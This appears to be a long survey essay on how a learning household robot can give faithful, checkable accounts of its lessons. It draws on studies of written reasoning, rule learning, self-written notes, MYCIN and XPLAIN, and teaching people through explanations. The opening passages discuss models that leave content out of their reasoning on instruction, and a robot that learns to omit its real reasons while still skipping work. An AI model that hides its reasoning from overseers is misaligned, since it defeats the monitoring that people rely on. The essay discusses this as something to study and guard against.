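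Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. Trinh and colleagues describe work by Emmons and colleagues, who argue that the necessary calculation must then appear in the text. When Emmons and colleagues inserted a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning, the final answer changed to match. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

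AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following an instruction, the result shows that they can hide content to some extent, but not how often they do so in normal use.

A household robot might learn to leave its real reasons out of its explanations without being told to. Suppose it writes, "I will skip the floor under the sofa because nobody looks there", and the owner objects. If training penalizes the robot for writing that sentence, it may stop writing such sentences but keep skipping the floor. The correction should therefore depend on whether the robot cleaned under the sofa, not on what it wrote.

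### Movements with no reason in words

Even a robot that honestly writes down all its reasoning will have no verbal reason for many of its movements. DeepThinkVLA produces seventy numbers from each short text to specify the robot's actions. "Turn the knob on the stove" limits what those numbers can be, but it doesn't determine how far the wrist turns in the fourth action. The model gets that from the image and its weights.

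Faster control leaves even less time to put reasons into words. If a controller adjusts a robot's grip 500 times a second and a language model takes half a second to write a sentence, the controller will make 250 adjustments before the sentence is finished. The sentence could state the purpose of them all, such as keeping the cup from slipping, but it couldn't have guided each one.

A robot can save time by writing out its reasoning while it moves, but the text can then fall behind the action. *Fast ECoT* tested a version that worked this way and found its reasoning generally less faithful, probably because of the delay.

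Sometimes the quantities behind a movement have no names either. The touch network in the medicine-bottle robot learned to compress 80 measurements from the glove into eight numbers, and to convert the robot's own sensor readings into the same eight. It used these numbers and the current action to predict the next action. Nobody assigned meanings to the eight numbers, so a complete answer to "Why did you push just then?" would have to include numbers the owner couldn't interpret.

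A truthful robot could give its reason for the task and admit that it has none in words for the movement: "I picked up the cup because you asked me to clear the table. I have no verbal reason for how hard I gripped it. A network set the force from my finger sensors." "I gripped it tightly because it was slippery" would be more satisfying, but the robot should say that only if someone has checked it. An engineer could check by giving the controller the sensor readings from a dry cup and seeing whether the grip loosens.

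The robot could also state facts about its movements that don't depend on its having a reason, such as how often it drops cups or the greatest force its fingers can apply. If a lesson changes the grip network, the engineer can run the old and new versions on the same cups and measure the difference. The robot could then tell its owner, "I will hold mugs with a force of about 11 newtons instead of 8." An owner with thin porcelain cups could refuse the lesson on that basis, even though nobody had put the network's reason for the change into words.

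## Learners that keep their lessons as rules or text

The cup robot changes its four numbers first, and someone then has to find a sentence that describes them. A learner can instead write down a rule or a sentence first and then act on it. The owner can read such a lesson before it takes effect and refuse it by crossing it out.

### Rules about other people's belongings

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) taught a Baxter robot which objects it may handle. The robot stores its lessons as rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means it must not throw away anything somebody owns. It may do anything the rules don't forbid.

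People can teach the program by correcting it on single objects. When someone forbids an action on an object, the program starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, trying to keep that object covered while covering as few permitted objects as possible. When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, the program narrows the rule.

This method would have handled the two evenings with the cup well. The owner permitted clearing an empty cup and forbade clearing a full one. On both evenings it was after eight and the owner was out. The rule "never clear a cup" wrongly forbids clearing the empty cup, and adding "after eight" or "if the owner is out" doesn't change that. Adding "if it is full" does, so the rule becomes "forbid clearing if the cup is full". The condition "if it is full and it is after eight" fits both evenings equally well, so the program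 also needs a preference for short rules.

People can also state a rule directly. The program may narrow the rule to fit earlier examples but doesn't broaden it. Tan and colleagues reason that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, but almost never means that the robot should leave everyone's things alone.

In one demonstration, the robot learned a rule from a few corrections and then refused a request because of it. In words, the lesson would be:

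- Observation: "You told me not to pick up object 2, which is Xuan's, or two other objects that have owners. You let me pick up object 3, which has no owner."
- Hypothesis: "I must not pick up anything that belongs to someone."
- Action: "I will not pick up object 4, because it is Xuan's."

All of this comes from records the robot uses: its list of permissions, its rule and its list of likely owners. The robot can cite the corrections that led to the rule, but it can't justify the rule by explaining why people object when others handle their things.

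Tan and colleagues also tested the method in simulation, with twenty blocks, three possible owners and three rules to learn. When the robot knew who owned what and heard the right answer for every block, its rules predicted 99.5% of the permissions correctly. This fell to 94.5% with answers for half the blocks and 78.7% with answers for a quarter. Assuming that everything is allowed would have been correct for 58.3%. When the robot had few answers or was unsure about ownership, its rules predicted most permissions correctly but often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones, though an owner could read such a rule and replace it.

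### Learning what an action does

The robot that arranges blocks and toys, described in the last section, can also learn rules about the physical world. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, Mota and Sridharan (2020) had it compare the expected result of each action with what it then observed. If an expected result doesn't appear, the robot's rules may be missing a condition for the action, for example that it can't pick up a block with another block on top. If something unexpected appears, the rules may be missing one of the action's effects.

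The robot then simulates the action in many starting situations, records which ones produce the surprise, and builds a decision tree that separates them from the rest. Branches with enough support become candidate rules. The robot keeps the candidates that hold on new examples and recur over several rounds of learning.

To test this, Mota and Sridharan deleted five rules and ran the learning program twenty times. Of the rules it produced, 69.2% matched a deleted rule exactly, and the program recovered 78.3% of the deleted rules. Counting rules with a superfluous condition raises these figures to 96% and 95.1%. One such rule was that the robot no longer holds an object after putting it down, provided it isn't holding some other object. The extra condition is irrelevant, but an owner might wonder what it was for. In real scenes, 55% of the robot's plans were wrong without the learned rules,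 and none were wrong with them.

The rules also let the robot explain how it came to believe something. It finds rules whose conclusion matches the belief, checks which of those rules had their conditions met, and repeats this for each condition until it reaches an observation or one of its own actions. The robot couldn't explain why it believed the white block was on the green can until it had learned what putting a block down does. It then answered, "Because I put the white block on the green can at step 4." These explanations cover beliefs about blocks and actions. They don't trace a learned rule back to the trials that produced it, although a program could store those too.

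Every learned rule has a strength that decays if the robot neither uses the rule nor learns it again, and the robot eventually deletes weak rules. This might worry an owner, because the robot should keep some rules even if it rarely needs them, such as what to do when a pan catches fire.

Both robots depend on a vocabulary written by people. Tan and colleagues supplied the actions and terms such as "owned by", "coloured" and "in area". Mota and Sridharan supplied sizes, shapes, surfaces and spatial relations, along with templates for the answers. Tan and colleagues' robot cannot express borrowing, so it can only approximate a norm that depends on who has borrowed what, using colours, places and owners. Both robots also need separate software to identify what the camera shows. Tan and colleagues' robot guesses an object's owner from its position, its colour and who handled it last, and a correct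 rule gives the wrong result if that guess is wrong.

### Sentences written from experience

A language model has a much larger vocabulary, so it can write lessons about things that no engineer listed. TidyBot, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2023, comes close to what the owner asked for at the start. A person gives a few examples, such as "yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer" and "dark purple shirts go in the closet". A language model summarises them in a sentence saying that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet, and the robot uses that sentence to decide where new items belong. In a written test, the summaries gave the right place for 91.2% of unseen objects, and the real robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

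TidyBot's examples came from a person. Other agents write lessons from their own attempts, usually in a loop:

1. Act. The model attempts a task while a program records what it observes, what it does and how the attempt ends.
2. Reflect. The same model or another one reads the record and looks for what went wrong.
3. Write. It adds a lesson to a text file or rewrites the file.
4. Retrieve. Before the next attempt, a program puts the file, or the relevant parts of it, into the model's prompt.

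Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues (2023), popularised a method in which an agent that fails a task analyses its behaviour in words, then tries the same task again with the analysis in its prompt. The model's weights stay fixed. Retrying the same task is of limited use in a household, where a robot can't repeat an event such as last night's dinner party.

In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) therefore tested lessons on tasks that the agent had not seen. One copy of a small model, the actor, performed tasks in simulated houses and grid worlds. Another copy, the writer, read the results and rewrote the actor's instructions. They trained the writer's weights by rewarding it when its new instructions raised the actor's success rate. On types of task absent from its training, the trained writer beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons. When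 the task was to cool an object and put it somewhere, for example, the actor succeeded 49.2% of the time with the trained writer's best instructions and 42.4% with the untrained writer's.

This reward depends on whether the text helps, so a false lesson that happens to improve behaviour earns as much as a true one. An owner who wants a true account could therefore be misled.

### Text compared with training

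A correction in words can carry more information than a score. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that keeps trying to go west where there is no path. Most moves in the game earn no points, including this one, so a method that learns from the score gets almost no signal. The transcript contains the game's reply, "You can't go that way", which a language model can turn into a rule at once.

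In one study, agents played the same game several times in a row and were scored on their total over all the attempts. After each game, a language model read the transcript and revised the agent's instructions, its memory and some of its settings. This method scored 57% higher than reinforcement learning, which adjusted the agent's weights between games. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps versions that do well on different practice cases, also outperformed reinforcement learning while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

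The comparison by He and colleagues favors text in one way. Every game restarted from an identical position, and the memory stored which action had earned points in which situation, so an agent could improve by repeating moves without learning anything general. Also, some of the changes weren't sentences. For example, the program could raise the model's "temperature", a number that controls how varied its choices are, and that change would mean little to an owner.

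In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-6-Astra controlled simulated robot arms by choosing each position of the gripper from camera images. The model wrote down the stages of the task from one recorded demonstration. It then practised up to fifteen times, and after each attempt it could rewrite a file of notes, limited to 32 kilobytes. The notes stayed fixed during the test.

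Over 510 test scenes from 26 tasks, the model succeeded 46.7% of the time without the notes and 81.7% with them. The best model that had learned these tasks by changing its weights reached 61.4%. The two systems use different models, so this isn't a clean comparison of text with weights, but it shows that a robot can improve a great deal with its weights fixed. One note on putting a peg into a hole is a warning that the peg can look aligned in one camera view while still centimetres above the opening. This is a lesson in the owner's sense because it includes what happened, what follows from it and what to check next time.

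The notes can be tedious to read. In a second set of tasks, they had grown to about 26 kilobytes, or several thousand words, by the last third of practice, and many lines consist of coordinates and angles. On tasks where the objects always started in the same layout, 66% of the gripper positions the model chose were within a centimetre of a position in its notes, compared with 19% where the layout varied. So the model seems to use some of its notes as general lessons and others as a list of positions that worked before.

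### A rule or a longer list

*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent has learned a rule or only written down each correction. The agent writes programs that count records, such as flights on expense claims. Its instructions say not to count flights in "review queue B8" and give Lufthansa as an example. Feedback during practice then shows that Thai Airways also belongs to B8 and ITA Airways does not. The hidden rule is that B8 contains the founding members of Star Alliance, so the agent should also exclude United Airlines, which has never appeared in feedback.

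The benchmark has 80 such rules in 20 sequences of four, and earlier rules stay in force as new ones are added. Qiu and colleagues checked beforehand that the model could identify the members of each group. They also checked that it couldn't guess the group without feedback, but could identify it from the feedback when told to look for a well-known group.

With GPT-6-Luna, three leading methods for writing lessons solved only 3% to 8% of the test cases that required the rule. Their programs left out 6% to 12% of the unseen members. With the raw record of practice in the prompt, the model solved 20% of the cases, so the step meant to extract a lesson had removed some of the evidence for it. One agent's notes listed the three airlines correctly and included the instruction, "Apply membership by the exact airline value, not by name similarity."

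Such caution is reasonable after two positive examples and one negative. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which practice introduced another member that the list had missed. The agents added that member to the list and still missed the next one. With the raw record, the score on that next member rose from 19.5% to 42%.

The stronger model, GPT-6-Sol, often found the rule, and with two of the methods it solved 59% to 60% of the cases from feedback alone. The weaker model, GPT-6-Luna, improved greatly when its instructions mentioned that labels stand for well-known groups. It had mostly struggled to think of a category at all.

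The most useful result for an owner is that they could have learned a good deal about how the agent would treat new cases by reading its notes. A language model classified what the notes contained without seeing the test results. When the notes named the group or listed its members, the programs left out 89% of the unseen members and correctly kept 93% of the non-members. When the notes held only the values from practice, the programs left out 9% of the unseen members, so even this list of exceptions, though a poor lesson, was a fairly accurate account of what the agent had learned.

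The owner would have learned much less by checking the agent on the corrected cases. One method passed 95% of its practice rounds but solved 8% of the cases that needed the rule. A household robot with the notes "clear the blue mug" and "clear the glass by the sink" would likewise pass any test with those two items. An owner who read the notes could see that the robot had missed the general rule and could supply it. When Qiu and colleagues gave two of the methods the names of the groups along with the feedback, those methods solved 52% to 57% of the cases, even with the weaker model.

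### Wrong rules from real failures

In that benchmark, the feedback identifies the right answer. After an ordinary failure, the agent must also work out which of its actions caused the failure. Ray and Goyal (2026) studied this problem in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, using two small language models playing text games. Human-written rules raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%, so the models could use good advice. Rules that the models wrote from their own failures brought no reliable gain.

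Better evidence did not fix this. Rules learned from full step-by-step records were better than rules learned from short summaries, but the agents still did slightly worse with them than with no learned rules. Ray and Goyal also let an agent try two actions from the same situation to find out which was better there. The agent then had to decide when else that preference should apply, and often got it wrong. GEPA raised success by 1.25 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

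One of them sorted 32 of the learned rules by hand:

| Kind of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Sound strategy with a clear trigger and response | 7 |
| Plausible but too vague to guide an action | 9 |
| Tied to a detail of one game, such as a particular room | 5 |
| Wrong about the goal or about what causes what | 9 |
| Impossible to carry out | 2 |

An owner could probably reject some of these rules just by reading them. One rule was to take a coin if the south door was open, even with no coin in view. The nine vague rules are a bigger problem because they sound sensible, so an owner would have no reason to reject them.

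Testing each rule before adopting it helped less than one might hope. With eight trial games per type, the program accepted a rule that cut success at finding coins from five games in twenty to one in twenty. It also rejected a rule for arithmetic games that raised success from one in twenty to two in twenty, though that difference is too small to mean much. Both models were small and old by 2026 standards, and GPT-6-Sol's results suggest that stronger models write better rules. But a household robot may also have only a few trials in which to test a rule.

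### Lessons that confirm themselves

Following a wrong lesson can keep a robot from getting evidence that the lesson is wrong. Suppose the cup robot writes, "Never clear cups after eight." It then leaves every cup alone in the evening, so the owner has nothing to approve or object to, and the note stays. If the robot takes silence as agreement, it counts each evening without an objection as further support for the note.

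In one test, Tan and colleagues' robot took silence as agreement. If nobody corrected a decision, the program stored it as another example of what people want. This was safe in the simulation, where a teacher corrected every mistake, including every failure to act. But a real owner will often overlook a cup that the robot could have cleared, and the program would then store leaving it there as something people want.

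A rule can also distort how the robot interprets new evidence. Suppose its only rule about rubbish is never to throw away anything that has an owner. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain can belongs to Alexis, the only person around, and someone stops it from throwing the can away. Tan and colleagues' program updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

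The robot's rule forbids throwing away the can if Alexis owns it, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. The robot has no other reason to forbid it, so P(forbidden) equals P(owned), which is 0.1. The robot therefore assigns probability 1 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 to Alexis owning the can. If the person objected because the can was still full, the robot has formed a false belief about who owns it, when the objection was evidence that its rule is incomplete.

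Tan and colleagues gave their robot two safeguards. When more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules instead of reinterpreting the objects. When it learns rules, it also excludes any ownership that it inferred from rules, so that a rule's conclusions don't count as evidence for that rule.

Agents that write their own notes run a similar risk when they also judge their own success. Yao and colleagues hid the official results from their robot during practice on some tasks, so it had to decide for itself whether an attempt had worked. Using its own judgement, it succeeded 80% of the time on the last five practice scenes of four such tasks, compared with 95% when it had seen the results and 35% without any notes. Yao and colleagues already tell the model to treat its notes as hypotheses, and they suggest also checking each rewrite before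 it enters the notes.

A household robot could store every lesson with the observations behind it and mark which came from a person and which it inferred. An owner who read "never clear cups after eight: one objection, twelve evenings without comment" would see how little evidence supported the rule. The robot could also ask to clear a cup one evening to find out whether the owner minds.

### The weights still decide how the text is read

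However, the sentence moves the robot only through a network that reads it, and the weights determine how the network interprets "empty" or "carefully". Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving GPT-6-Astra's notes to two other models. All three models also had the written list of stages.

| Model | Success without the notes | Success with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 60.8% | 81.5% |
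| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.8% | 13.1% |

The notes helped every model, so they contain useful information about the tasks. But with the same notes, one model succeeded 81.5% of the time and another 13.1%. If a manufacturer replaced the robot's language model, the wording of the owner's approved lessons would not change, but the robot might behave quite differently.

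Part of the gap came from something missing from GPT-6-Astra's notes. GPT-6-Astra nearly always closed the gripper fully when lifting an object, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often closed it only to about the object's width, which doesn't squeeze the object. GPT-6-Astra made this mistake so rarely that its notes don't mention it. Experts writing instructions for beginners leave things out for the same reason.

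Text also helps only where the model that reads it controls the behaviour. When GPT-6-Astra moved the arm directly, notes raised its success on four high-precision tasks from 15% to 47.5%. When it delegated movements to a separate network with fixed weights, notes raised success only from 22.5% to 25%, a difference of one attempt in forty. The notes could change when it called the network but not how the network moved the arm. Some skills didn't improve, and after fifteen practice attempts the robot still never put away a laptop and headphones.

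A model may also be given a rule and apply it badly. When Qiu and colleagues told GPT-6-Luna the names of the hidden groups but gave it no feedback, it solved only 40% of the cases that needed them and wrongly left out 42% of the non-members. In Ray and Goyal's study, human-written rules made no difference to success in three of the eight types of game. The models may have ignored the rules, or the rules may not have helped.

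As the objection says, the text doesn't fully describe the robot's behaviour, but it is more useful as a record of change. If the weights stay fixed, the new sentence is the only difference between yesterday's robot and today's. An engineer can run the model on the same situations with and without the sentence, and attribute any consistent difference to it. Deleting the sentence restores the old robot exactly. The sentence may have effects it doesn't mention. For example, a model told to clear empty cups might also start clearing empty vases. But the owner knows what changed and can undo it, which is much harder after an update to millions of weights.

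### Whether learning itself needs explanations

So far, the explanation has been something extra that the owner asks for. Thórisson (2021), in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, argues that a sufficiently general learner needs explanations for its own purposes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learner in a complex world keeps meeting things it doesn't know, and it sees only a small part of them at a time.
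2. It must therefore form hypotheses, many of which will be wrong or will conflict with each other.
3. To decide which to keep, it has to weigh arguments for and against each one in the light of its experience and goals.
4. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
5. So a learner that can master new subjects without a teacher must generate explanations.

If this is right, a robot that learns without explaining anything to itself will eventually reach a limit, and the owner's request would fit well with what good learning needs anyway. But Thórisson means only internal explanations, which a rabbit learning its way through a forest would also have, though it can't tell anyone about them. So even if the argument is right, the robot might not be able to put its explanations into words.

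The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Thórisson uses "explanation" broadly, for any process that judges competing hypotheses by the evidence, whether or not the learner could state it. Ordinary training arguably fits this definition, since it also favours some settings of the weights over others, but Thórisson excludes it because a network's knowledge has no separate parts that the learner can inspect and revise one at a time. The argument must then show that broad learning is impossible without such parts. Language models count against this claim because they have acquired very broad abilities through ordinary training, although they had some outside help, since people chose their training data.

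When lessons arrive as a few corrections, looking for an explanation seems to help the learner as well as the owner. In Qiu and colleagues' benchmark, agents whose notes contained a category that explained the corrections handled new cases well, while agents whose notes only listed the corrections did not. Text notes also have the separate parts that Thórisson asks for, since an agent can revise one line without changing the others.

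### Moving a lesson from text into weights

Notes grow, and the model has to read them every time, which is too slow for a robot catching a falling cup. One solution is to keep a new lesson as text until the owner has approved it and it has worked for a while, then train it into the weights. Ray and Goyal mention a related method, JERP, that learns written rules and weights together.

Goel and colleagues made their test copies in much the same way, by fine-tuning a model on answers it had given under an instruction. If the training works, the copy behaves as though the lesson were still in its prompt.

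But the new weights may not contain exactly what the owner approved. Training can fail to instil a habit, as it did in some of Shenoy and colleagues' copies, or add something nobody wrote down, as in subliminal learning. The owner also can no longer remove the lesson by deleting its text.

After training, an engineer can use the approved sentence to check what the model learned, by running the old model with the sentence and the new model without it on the same situations. If the two consistently differ, the training either missed part of the lesson or added something to it. The owner can then keep the old model and the sentence until the engineer finds out why.

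## Whether the owner can judge the account

Even if a sentence matches the robot's behaviour exactly, the owner must understand it well enough to foresee what the robot will do, and must have some reason to think the lesson is good, before deciding whether to approve it. Reading a rule doesn't by itself give the owner that reason, as researchers discovered in the 1970s with a program whose rules anyone could read.

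### Rules without reasons

MYCIN was an early medical program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections and could show its users the rules behind a diagnosis. Its explanations began as an aid to programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that a debugging command displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the question to doctors.

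When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type "WHY". If the question was whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection), MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, and printed the rule connecting the two. A second "WHY" produced the next rule in the chain, and a third led to the goal of identifying the organism causing the infection.

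All these answers came from the rules, so they were faithful, but MYCIN couldn't explain why any of the rules was right. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained no information about this, and didn't need any to apply the rule correctly.

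Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and tried to use its rules to teach medical students. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) describes the tetracycline rule as an early puzzle. Clancey knew what all its words meant but couldn't see why it was correct.

The reason for a rule matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who knows that the danger is discoloured teeth can break the rule if a child might otherwise die, while one who knows only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would be worse than the infection. Similarly, "never move papers on the desk" could be meant to keep the papers in order or to protect privacy. An owner who knows which can judge whether the robot should move them when a glass of water tips over.

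Clancey found that the rules rested on four kinds of justification: the identifying properties of a thing, a causal process, a definition, or a common-sense fact about the world. Many household lessons also depend on what somebody wants. These are easier to judge in one respect, because an owner can reject "you want empty cups cleared" on their own authority but needs evidence to judge "mugs slip if I hold them with less than 11 newtons".

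Causal justifications can go on forever, since each step can be explained in finer detail. Clancey observed that people stop asking when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as an undesirable change to the body. But a familiar explanation can be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, although it still helped students remember a correct rule.

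Sometimes there is no good reason for what a system does. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in order of their numbers, which depended on when someone had entered the rules. If a doctor asked why it tested one cause before another, the true answer was often that the rule for the first cause had a lower number.

### Programs that keep the reasons

If the reasons are lost while people write a program, one solution is to record them as they write. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes XPLAIN, which did this for a program that advised doctors on digitalis. Digitalis strengthens the heartbeat, but too much is poisonous, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it.

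An older version of the program could translate its code into English. For a patient with high calcium, it reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". A doctor could work out that the dose would fall by a quarter, but not why it should. Other lines described record-keeping that had nothing to do with medicine.

XPLAIN instead wrote the program itself and kept its working:

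1. It started from the goal of giving digitalis and divided it into smaller goals, such as anticipating poisoning.
2. It looked for a general principle that served the goal. One was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangers.
3. It looked for medical facts that fitted the principle. Low potassium can disturb the heart's pace-setting and lead to a dangerous rhythm, and so can digitalis.
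4. It wrote code to ask for the potassium level and reduce the dose if the level was low.
5. It stored the goal, the principle and the facts along with the code.

When a doctor asked why the program had prompted for the potassium level, XPLAIN turned this stored record into a few sentences. If the program then prompted for the calcium level, XPLAIN could point out that the same reasoning applied.

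A household robot could keep a similar record. It could derive "leave full cups alone" from the principle "don't take away things people are still using" and the assumption that a full cup is probably still in use. The owner could accept the principle but correct the assumption, for example by explaining that cups left overnight are no longer in use. The reasons would also be faithful, because the robot would have derived the rule from them.

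XPLAIN could do this because people had already supplied the principles and facts. If one of the facts had been wrong, XPLAIN would have produced a clear justification that accurately showed how it arrived at a bad dose. A robot that adjusts weights has no such derivation to store.

Swartout also had medical students and junior doctors try the older program in 1979 and ask questions aloud. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that they asked how it calculated things, why its actions were reasonable and what its terms meant. One user didn't know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but unchanging. The XPLAIN system didn't address questions about meaning, but an owner would also need to ask them about a word like "empty".

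Ten years after the tetracycline paper, Clancey proposed a different kind of justification, which records what was wrong with the previous version. This would suit a learning robot well. It could say, "My old rule was to clear every cup. On Tuesday I cleared a full one and you objected. I propose to leave full cups alone." The robot doesn't need a theory of why people want to keep full cups. But the record supports the new rule only as far as Tuesday's objection does, and the owner may have objected for some reason other than the cup being full.

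### Whether the explanation teaches anything

An owner can read a rule and its reasons, agree with them, and still be unable to use them. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard with three levels, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises. A weak learner gets better at its task. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples themselves.

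Researchers can test this by comparing two groups:

explanatory effect = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone

In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated that people could apply a program's definition of a concept to new cases, even though they couldn't reliably work out the concept from examples. The concept was about relationships, and the program learned it through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples.

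The effect can also be negative. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns claiming territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers tested people on 15 positions, trained them on others and tested them again. During training, one group saw only which moves were right, while the other also saw explanations generated from rules a program had learned.

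People did significantly better with explanations that were short and easy to apply than on their own, but significantly worse with explanations that were not. The researchers propose two requirements for a useful explanation. First, the learner must not have to search through too many possible rules. With four rule templates, three known terms and at most two conditions per rule, their formula gives 4 × 3³ = 108 possible rules. That makes 11,664 ways to fill a pair of rules and about 1.26 million to fill a set of three.

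Second, applying the explanation must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. A well-chosen term can make this possible. In noughts and crosses, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line with the third square empty. The rule "Make two pairs and leave your opponent with none" lets a player find a winning move without imagining the opponent's replies. A rule that spells out every reply may be just as correct but much harder to use.

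*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood some concepts better after learning a simpler one first. An owner might therefore understand a robot's rule for cups better if the robot first explained what it counts as "in use".

Language models could easily write such explanations, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had a program learn to find faults in electrical circuits and had language models put its strategy into words. The best test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a four–four split provides one bit of information, while a one–seven split provides 0.54 bits.

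They compared 144 people in three groups. One group learned from practice alone, one also received the language models' explanations, and one received short explanations by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems. Among the 56 people who had started well, only the experts' explanations helped with circuits, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

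Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations higher than older, handmade ones, even though that older kind had taught people in earlier experiments. The judges gave higher ratings to depth and detail, which may have been the problem. The models that wrote the explanations are now old, and newer ones may write better, but a manufacturer should still test its robot's explanations on people rather than rely on a language model's ratings.

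Michie's standard doesn't quite meet an owner's needs either, because it measures whether people learn to do the task. An owner needs to know what the robot will do, including its mistakes. An explanation could teach someone when to clear cups but leave them unaware that the robot does something else.

### A robot that names what it is unsure of

An account may be easier to judge if it includes a specific request. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes such a request when it detects a gap in what people have taught it. It learns to carry a mug across a table from someone guiding its arm. It scores each path on the mug's tilt, height above the table, and distance from a laptop and a nearby person.

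If the demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances, the teacher may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. The robot models the probability of a demonstrated path as

P(path) ∝ exp(Σᵢ *β*ᵢ *θ*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ)

Here *φ*ᵢ is the path's value for feature *i*, *θ*ᵢ is how much the teacher cares about that feature, and *β*ᵢ is how closely the teacher attended to it during the demonstration. If *β*ᵢ is 0, the term is 0 whatever *θ*ᵢ is, so the demonstrations can't show whether the teacher cares about the feature.

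To find neglected features, the robot uses a variance test:

1. For each feature, it calculates the variance across the demonstrations, which is the sum of the squared differences from the average, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations.
2. It compares this with the variances in simulations where a teacher attended to the feature and where the teacher ignored it.
3. It considers every possible set of neglected features and picks the one that best explains all the variances, also allowing for which features are likely to matter.
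4. It puts the name of the feature into a fixed sentence, "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]", and asks for demonstrations that focus on it.

For example, distances of 20, 50 and 80 centimetres from the laptop have a variance of 900. If such a variance is eight times as common among simulated teachers who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it, and the two kinds of teacher were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the teacher ignored the laptop is 8/9, about 89%. The robot then assumes that the teacher attended mainly to the named feature in the new demonstrations and to the other features in the old ones. In simulation, it generally learned faster this way than by asking about random features.

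The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for demonstrations with no guidance. In the second, it showed the path it currently rated best before asking. In the third, it named the neglected feature. They measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths the robot would choose, as a share of the range between the worst and best available paths.

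| Request | Change in reward | Workload (0 to 100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range, and the differences in workload and preference were not significant. The gain also depended on the assumption about attention, which the researchers applied only when the robot had named a feature. Without it, the result for that condition was −0.017, about the same as for the others. With the assumption applied to all three conditions, naming the feature still gave the best result, but the difference was not significant.

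So the sentence may have helped mainly by justifying the learning program's assumption about what people were attending to. That is still useful, and the assumption seems to have been right. People who heard the sentence overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while those who only watched the robot's path often misidentified the problem.

Even this short sentence was ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The standard deviation of their distances from the laptop was more than twice as large as without guidance.

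The robot can ask only about features that engineers have named in advance. If the owner worries about a phone on the table and "distance to the phone" isn't on the list, the robot can't ask about it. The reward is also linear, so each feature has a fixed weight. The robot therefore can't learn to avoid the laptop only when the mug is full unless someone adds a feature for that combination. In the study with people, the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the results don't show whether people would notice if it named the wrong one.

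### Teaching people to predict a robot

Asking people to predict what a robot will do in a new situation tests their understanding more directly. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used this test with 39 people and two simulated robots. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package and decide whether driving through mud was worse than taking a detour. The other had to decide whether fetching a skateboard was worth the trip. Coloured shapes stood in for the mud and other features so people couldn't rely on what they already knew.

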